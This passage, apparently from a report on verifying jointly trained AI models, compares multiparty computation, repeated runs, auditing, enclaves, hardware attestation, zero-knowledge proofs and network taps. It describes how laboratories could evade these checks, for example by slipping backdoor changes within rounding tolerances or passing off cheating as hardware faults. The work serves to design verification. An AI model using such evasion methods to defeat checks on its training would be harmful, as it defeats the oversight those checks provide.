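Whether this deters a laboratory from cheating depends on what happens when it is caught. Under one version of the definition, a laboratory that cheats may learn the others' secrets even if they detect the cheating. Cheating then loses money on average if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. Under a stronger version, a laboratory that is caught learns nothing, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it. The table shows the penalty above which cheating loses money on average.

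| Gain from cheating | Probability of detection | Penalty if the cheat keeps the gain | Penalty if it gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 1/2 | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| $2 billion | 9/10 | $2.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| $10 billion | 9/10 | $11.1 billion | $1.1 billion |

In the first row, for example, a penalty of $5 billion would be enough, because half of it, $2.5 billion, exceeds the gain. Such sums are plausible for these companies. In June, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's latest valuation at $965 billion, so a scandal that lowered its value by 1% would cost its shareholders nearly $10 billion. But a fine of any size might not deter a laboratory that expected a decisive lead over everyone else.

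Deterrence works better against cheating that has to be repeated than against changing the test score, which takes only one false message. If a laboratory has to falsify ten training steps and each has an even chance of detection, it escapes detection on all ten about once in a thousand times.

With an honest majority, the laboratories have little reason to accept the odds that covert security offers, because checking everything adds so little work. *Verifiable Computation in Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (Laud and Pankova, 2014) adds a check after a semi-honest run. The check adds almost no work to the run itself, and a party that cheats has only a negligible chance of escaping detection. However, the parties already have the result by then. The four laboratories would have to do the check before opening the weights, or a laboratory that cheated could leave with the model. Covert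 security would save more work in a protocol for a dishonest majority, where full protection against malicious parties requires the most work.

A penalty also requires proof. If hardware faults cause most of the mismatches, a laboratory can blame a fault, and the others may believe it. If cheating is detected with probability 9/10 but only a third of detected cases lead to a penalty, the probability of a penalty is 3/10. A $5 billion penalty would then cost a cheat $1.5 billion on average, which no longer outweighs a gain of $2 billion. Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin, in *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, describe protocols in which the honest parties obtain a certificate that proves the cheating to outsiders. A regulator could then impose a penalty without having taken part, provided that one of the laboratories chose to hand over the certificate.

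### Using the protocol against a rival

A laboratory may join the run to slow it down. Suppose laboratory 4 is training its own model elsewhere, while laboratories 1 to 3 depend on the joint one. Under the fair variant of Tetrad, laboratory 4 can send a false number and make everybody repeat the last six hours. If it does this in half of all intervals, the ninety-day run takes 180 days. Cheating that often would soon attract suspicion. But if the others accept that hardware faults cause 5% of intervals to fail, laboratory 4 can cheat at that rate and add almost five days to the run without giving them a reason to act.

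Delays are harder to judge than false numbers. To treat a missing message as a deviation, the laboratories have to set a time limit. The Llama run would need about 975,000 steps of 19,000 rounds each, or 18.5 billion rounds in total. If ordinary network trouble pushed one round in a billion over the limit, it would cause about 18 false alarms. A generous limit would avoid these but would let a laboratory slow the run deliberately. With a limit of one second, laboratory 4 could delay every answer by 10 milliseconds without breaking a rule, which would add almost six years to the run. The agreement would therefore have to set a minimum average speed as well as a limit for single messages. Even then, the others couldn't easily tell whether a slow laboratory was acting in bad faith or had a poor connection.

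Laboratory 4 can also try to have an honest rival excluded. If the parties in Fantastic Four always exclude the suspect with the lower number, laboratory 4 can get laboratory 3 excluded by starting a dispute with it. The parties would do better to choose between the two suspects at random, because laboratory 4 would then be as likely to be excluded as laboratory 3. If only one laboratory is cheating, laboratories 1 and 2 are honest and can make the random choice.

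In the robust variant of Tetrad, P1 could also send a false number just to make the parties hand the run to P0. If P0 is P1's ally, the honest laboratories will then give it their secrets, as the protocol requires. Even if P0 is honest, the secrets go to a competitor. Rival laboratories should therefore prefer the fair variant with frequent checkpoints, although a saboteur can stop a run more easily under it.

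A laboratory has less reason to stop the run if the others can prove that it did so. Baum, Orsini and Scholl's *Efficient secure multiparty computation with identifiable abort* presents a protocol for a dishonest majority that lets the honest parties agree on the identity of a corrupt party after an abort. In the four-party protocols, signatures on every message would help to settle disputes over what a laboratory sent, but not over whether it sent anything. If laboratory 4 says it sent a message and laboratory 1 says nothing arrived, a signature can't show which of them is lying. The laboratories would need an independent record of the traffic between them, such as one from the network taps that some verification proposals include.

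## Repetition, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs: checking a run without changing it

The simplest way to check a training run is to repeat it. Suppose three providers each train the whole model on their own chips, with the same program, data and random seeds. If at most one cheats, as the four-party protocols also assume, at least two copies of the weights will match, and the matching copies are correct. The providers can compare copies during the run by exchanging a 32-byte hash of the weights at a checkpoint every six hours. Over ninety days, these hashes total less than 12 kilobytes per provider.

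If an ordinary run costs $100 million, three copies cost $300 million. Two copies would reveal cheating, but the third shows which copy is right. Four-party computation would take hundreds of times the ordinary chip time, even before counting network costs. Ensuring a correct result therefore accounts for about $200 million of the extra cost of four-party computation, and secrecy accounts for the remaining billions.

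Repetition doesn't keep the data or the model secret, because every provider holds both from the start and can copy them. A customer that already trusts several cloud companies with its data has little reason to use MPC instead, but rival laboratories using repetition would be giving one another the data and models they want to protect.

### Why honest copies differ

Comparing hashes works only if honest providers get bit-for-bit identical weights. Floating-point numbers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and different types of GPU split it differently. MPC adds whole numbers, and their sum is the same in any order.

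For *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same image classifier on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and order of data. The three trained models had different weights, and their accuracies were 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7%. Each type of GPU reproduced its own results, but this is not guaranteed in general. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on proofs for language models, 4 of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input produced different text from the first run.

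One remedy is to use software that fixes the order of every addition. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that gives the same results, bit for bit, on different GPUs. Large matrix products take up to 30% longer with it, and training a Llama model with a billion weights takes about 60% longer. At that rate, three copies of a run take 4.8 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run.

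Most newer work concerns inference, the use of a trained model. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical outputs from linear layers on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. Another team reduced the drop to about 34% and helped extend the method to reproducible reinforcement learning.

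### Repeating the run only after a complaint

Srivastava and colleagues' scheme is called optimistic because the client accepts the model by default and asks an auditor to repeat the run only if the client becomes suspicious. The auditor may own different GPUs from the trainer, so the scheme has to remove the differences in results that the hardware causes.

The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits, which removes most differences between its results and the auditor's. A few remain because the two parties' values fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If both parties round to whole numbers, for example, the trainer's 2.4999 becomes 2 and the auditor's 2.5001 becomes 3. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

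The trainer records a rounding direction only for values near a rounding boundary and "ignore" for all others, because copying every direction could introduce errors. For example, if the trainer gets 2.9999 and the auditor gets 3.0001, both should round to 3, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "up" would get 4.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this log on full training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuning of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Every pair of the three GPU types produced identical weights. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, but the trainer can't predict which ones, so it has to log far more. For ResNet-50, the compressed log takes up to 96 megabytes per step, or about 7.5 terabytes for the whole run.

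The trainer needed 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the increase to writing the log to disk. They also list the delay from higher precision as a limitation. This delay could be large on AI chips, which get their speed from using low-precision numbers.

A dishonest trainer could also use its rounding decisions to influence the model. With 20 to 25 ambiguous values per step, it has between 1.5 million and 2 million such decisions over the ResNet-50 run. Each changes one number very slightly, and the trainer still has to use the agreed data and program. Srivastava and colleagues argue that these limits prevent it from inserting an arbitrary backdoor, but they call for more research on what such a trainer could achieve.

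### Narrowing a dispute to one step

If the auditor's final weights differ from the trainer's, a judge has to find out who is right without repeating the whole run. Both parties keep hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it and the top one covers the whole run. When the top hashes differ, the parties compare the two hashes below, follow the first one that differs, and repeat this down the tree. With a million checkpoints, they need about 20 comparisons to find the first interval on which they disagree. The judge then repeats only that interval of training.

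Arun and colleagues narrow the dispute further, to a single operation such as one matrix product. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The providers can save 20 checkpoints rather than every step, then rerun the disputed interval, saving 20 more closely spaced checkpoints, and so on. This adds less than 6% to the work of training.

This procedure has two advantages over the four-party protocols. It identifies the cheater with evidence that an outsider can recompute, whereas a mismatch in Tetrad leaves several suspects. It also needs only one honest provider, however many take part, because the referee decides by recomputing, not by counting votes. But if all the providers cheat in the same way, the referee sees no dispute and accepts the false result.

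Having two providers run Arun and colleagues' software costs about 3.2 times as much as an ordinary run. The main obstacle is again secrecy, because the referee needs the training data and an auditor who repeats the run needs the weights as well. Srivastava and colleagues note that a company with a closed model would accept only auditors it trusts with those weights.

### Spot checks inside an enclave

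A verifier can avoid most of the work of repeating a run by repeating only a sample of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTune, a system for clients who send data to a provider for fine-tuning but are not allowed to see the provider's model. The repetition takes place in an enclave, a sealed-off area of a processor on the provider's premises, and the client learns only the outcome.

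AFTune divides the run into a grid of blocks, each covering, for example, four layers and eight training steps. The provider trains on ordinary GPUs, saves the values that pass from one block to the next, and sends the client their hashes. Afterwards, the client picks blocks at random, and the enclave recomputes them from the saved values. The enclave had 16 gigabytes of memory in the tests, which is enough for a block but not for the whole model.

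AFTune made fine-tuning take 18 to 36% longer for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 14 to 32% longer for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. Checking one block took 21 to 84 seconds. By contrast, training a much smaller image model entirely inside the enclave took 31 times as long as ordinary training.

AFTune needs a lot of storage. For 2,048 training examples with Llama, the provider had to save at least 131 gigabytes. At that rate, a million examples would take about 64 terabytes. The provider can instead save only the hashes, but then it has to repeat the whole run to answer a challenge.

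The client's chance of catching cheating depends on how much of the run the provider falsifies. If the client checks ten of 1,000 blocks, it has about a 65% chance of catching a provider that falsified 100 of them, but only a 1% chance if the provider falsified one. Four-party computation would catch the single block because it checks every multiplication. Jin and colleagues suggest choosing blocks according to the threat. For instance, to look for poisoned data, the client can check just the first block of layers at each step.

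The enclave's processor rounds differently from a GPU, so AFTune accepts small differences instead of requiring identical bits. Jin and colleagues tested whether an attack could hide within that tolerance. The smallest changes to the weights that planted a backdoor were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors in training. Attacks on the model's answers did fit within the tolerance for 16-bit numbers, so inference has to use at least 32 bits. A provider might still try to spread a larger change to the weights over many blocks, keeping the change in each block within the tolerance.

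### Hardware that signs for its work

When providers use MPC only to add up their updates, it cannot show how each provider computed its own. *VerifiableFL*, by Guo, Paverd and colleagues, uses hardware attestation to show this. In attestation, a processor uses a key certified by its manufacturer to sign a statement about the software it is running.

VerifiableFL works as follows:

1. Each task in the run, such as training on local data or averaging the updates, runs in an isolated environment that other software on the machine cannot alter.
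2. When the task finishes, a separate security processor signs a record with hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs.
3. An auditor collects the records and links each output to the task that used it as an input.

The result is a graph that leads from the datasets to the finished model. If a provider alters an update on its way to the others, the hashes no longer match and a link is missing. If it skips a step that removes personal information, the graph has the wrong shape. If it changes its dataset between rounds, a new hash appears.

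Guo and colleagues call these environments exclaves, because they protect integrity but keep nothing secret from the machine's owner. Ordinary enclaves also try to hide the data in memory, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to read it, for example from patterns in timing. An attacker who gets a signing key this way can forge attestations. An exclave keeps no such key in memory, and the only secret is in the security processor.

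In the tests, four data providers trained six small models, the largest being GPT-2 with 124 million weights. VerifiableFL reduced training speed by less than 12% for every model and by less than 10% for GPT-2. Checking the records of 100 providers over 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds. Real exclaves need firmware changes that only AMD can make, so Guo and colleagues imitated exclaves on existing hardware, with slightly weaker security.

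The checks work even if all participants collude, but everybody has to trust the chip maker. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody physically extracts a key from the security processor, because of the cost and expertise this would take. That is reasonable for hospitals, but a leading AI laboratory or a state has the money and the experts, and it would have the machine in its own building for months. With one extracted key, it could sign records of training that never took place.

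Hardware could also provide secrecy with little slowdown. In the same tests, existing confidential virtual machines, which hide the data from the machine's owner, slowed GPT-2 training by less than 4%. Laboratories that trusted the chip maker and were not worried about leaks would therefore not need MPC. States are harder to convince, because a few companies control the designs of these chips.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

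A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or its chips. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of inference, proofs of every training step, and proofs of some property of the training or the finished model.

Proving every step takes far more work than training. Arun and colleagues estimate that proving a program's execution takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running it. They put the time to prove one training step with Kaizen, a proof system from 2024, at 15 minutes, while Srivastava and colleagues put it at 22. The network in that test had only ten million weights. Provers can combine the proofs of all steps into one short certificate, which saves the verifier time, but they still have to prove each step.

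Proving how well a finished model performs is much easier. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then proves the model's score on them without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to verify. At that rate, proving the score on a thousand questions would take about 36 hours.

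The four laboratories that had to show a score of 40 or less could use such a proof to prevent any two of them from changing a 42 to a 38. However, the proof doesn't depend on the training steps, so it can't verify the data or the amount of compute used.

Proof times also vary widely between systems. In *Seal, Then Sample*, one inference with a large model took 13.9 hours to run and prove, but 97% of that time went into repeating the inference in whole-number arithmetic, not into the proof itself.

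### A proposal for a frontier run

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to avoid both the enormous cost and the whole-number arithmetic. Nobody has built the system yet. It would work in four stages:

1. Before the run, the trainer publishes hashes of the dataset, the initial weights and an exact description of a training step. It proves that it carried out the first step correctly on examples that the auditor picked.
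2. During the run, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and the trainer publishes the hashes.
3. A tap on the network between the servers hashes the messages they exchange. Without this independent witness, the trainer could publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place.
4. The auditor reveals which steps and values it wants to check only after the trainer can no longer change the hashes. The trainer repeats the chosen steps and proves that the values match the hashes and follow from one another.

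The proof covers the floating-point operations that the GPU performed, including their rounding, so it can't use a well-known shortcut for checking that A times B equals C. In that shortcut, a verifier multiplies both sides by a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less work than repeating the product. With floating-point numbers, the two sides round differently, so the test would reject correct results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore have the auditor pick 4,605 entries of C at random and check only those.

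If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the auditor misses the error with probability 10⁻²⁰. If 0.1% are wrong, it misses the error about one time in a hundred. But one of the matrices in the example has about 34 million entries. If just one of them were false, the sample would have a one in 7,300 chance of including it, even if the auditor chose the right matrix at the right step.

The next table separates the measurements from the estimates. All the estimates are for the Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million.

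| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the GPUs repeat results exactly | 1.6–8.2% | Measured with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate that assumes better software |
| Storing recent weights | under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proofs in answer to challenges | 0.33% | Estimate |
| Total | about 2–10% | Estimate |

The measured overhead rose with the length of the texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. These figures apply to one way of dividing a model among GPUs. Another common way, tensor parallelism, splits each layer between GPUs. In that case, the available settings for exact repetition reduced the network's bandwidth by at least 64%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect special software to avoid this loss.

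They contrast their total with an estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 5 × 10⁵. At that rate, the $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Sampling explains much of the difference. Proving one full step, with sampled entries, would cost about $14,000. The budget in the table covers ten of these proofs and many smaller checks in a run of 100,000 steps. Proving every step this way would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget. The 2 to 10% therefore pays for a good chance of catching extensive cheating, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof of the whole run.

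That may be enough to enforce a limit on compute, because a trainer can't break such a limit with one false number. If it trains on twice the declared data, about half the steps use undeclared examples, and seven random checks have a 99% chance of catching it. If it trains for more steps than declared, the tap records too many exchanges. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of these checks at $15,000 to $25,000.

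Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass. Earlier systems did this in whole-number arithmetic. zkDL proved backward passes for image networks with tens of millions of weights, and VeriLoRA did so for one step of training an adapter on a language model with 13 billion weights. Nobody has yet proved one in native floating-point arithmetic for a model with even a million weights, and a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign of the protocol. Another problem is matching the bytes on the network to the numbers in the computation. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, models that use only part of their weights for each token, or training across several data centres. Cloud providers that wanted to train a model together would need it to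 cover several data centres.

### Network taps and false alarms

Another design from 2026 is meant for agreements between rival states and for existing servers. Taps on the optical links into and out of a group of servers hash everything that passes and send the hashes to the other state, while the owner keeps the traffic. When the other state challenges a random sample of hashes, the owner has to enter the matching traffic into a sealed evaluation environment on its own premises. There, each state's computers repeat the computation and compare their results, so neither state has to trust the other's chips. The only parts both states have to trust are simple optical ones, such as splitters, which they can inspect.

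Critics object that exact repetition requires the training framework, mathematical libraries, compiler, communication software and data pipeline to behave identically, and an update to any of them can break the match. This burden would fall on honest users too, giving them a reason to move serious work to servers without taps, which the scheme cannot monitor.

The objection is weaker for inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that the only truly unpredictable operations were those in which threads race to update the same number, and developers can avoid these. Training is harder to check because each step depends on all the earlier ones and the servers exchange far more data. Even the tap proposal recommends starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready. It treats training across several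 data centres as a special case that would need random sampling of the links between them.

False alarms are a problem for both designs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 silent hardware errors in a run of Llama's size, and any single error looks the same as a deliberate change, so a trainer could disguise its cheating as hardware errors. In the tap design, software also has to judge whether a computation was allowed, for example whether a model served a forbidden purpose. If it checked a million computations a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, inspectors would have 100 false alarms a day. Critics point out that a cheat could then stay within the usual number of alarms and let inspectors get used to dismissing them. The two states would need an agreed procedure for telling faults from fraud, and the tap proposal does not specify most of it.

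### The methods side by side

All the alternatives to MPC except confidential hardware let at least one company read the data and the model. This is a drawback when several laboratories want to pool data that none of them may see, but not when a laboratory trains its own model on its own data and only has to convince an outsider. The table gives overheads as multiples of an ordinary run. These figures are measured unless marked otherwise, and come from very different models and machines.

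| Method | Cost | Trust required | Who can read the data and model | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-party computation | Hundreds of times the chip time, plus communication (estimate) | At most one of four parties cheats | Nobody, until the parties open the weights | 138 million weights, single training steps |
| Repetition by three providers | 3, or 4.8 with Arun and colleagues' software (calculated) | At most one cheats; with a referee, one honest provider is enough | All three providers | 1 billion weights, for the reproducible arithmetic |
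| Optimistic auditing (Srivastava and colleagues) | 1.2–1.4, plus 1.3–1.7 for an audit | One honest auditor | Trainer and auditor | 23 million weights in full training, 117 million in fine-tuning |
| AFTune (Jin and colleagues) | 1.14–1.36, plus the checks | The enclave's maker; cheating extensive enough for a sample to catch | Provider; the client sees only its own data | 14 billion weights, fine-tuning |
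| VerifiableFL (Guo and colleagues) | Under 1.12 | The chip maker; no physical theft of keys | Each provider reads its own data; all read the model | 124 million weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | At least 10,000 (estimate) | Only the cryptography | Trainer | Tens of millions of weights when training all of them; 13 billion for one step of training an adapter |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | 131 seconds per text, after training | Only the cryptography | Trainer | 13 billion weights, main operations only |
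| Sampled proofs with a network witness (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 1.02–1.10 (estimate) | The network tap; cheating extensive enough for a sample to catch | Trainer | Not built; exact repetition tested with 7 billion weights |
| Network taps with sealed evaluation | Under 1.1 (target) | Physical inspection; each state trusts its own computers | Owner; the other state's computers inside the sealed environment | Not built |
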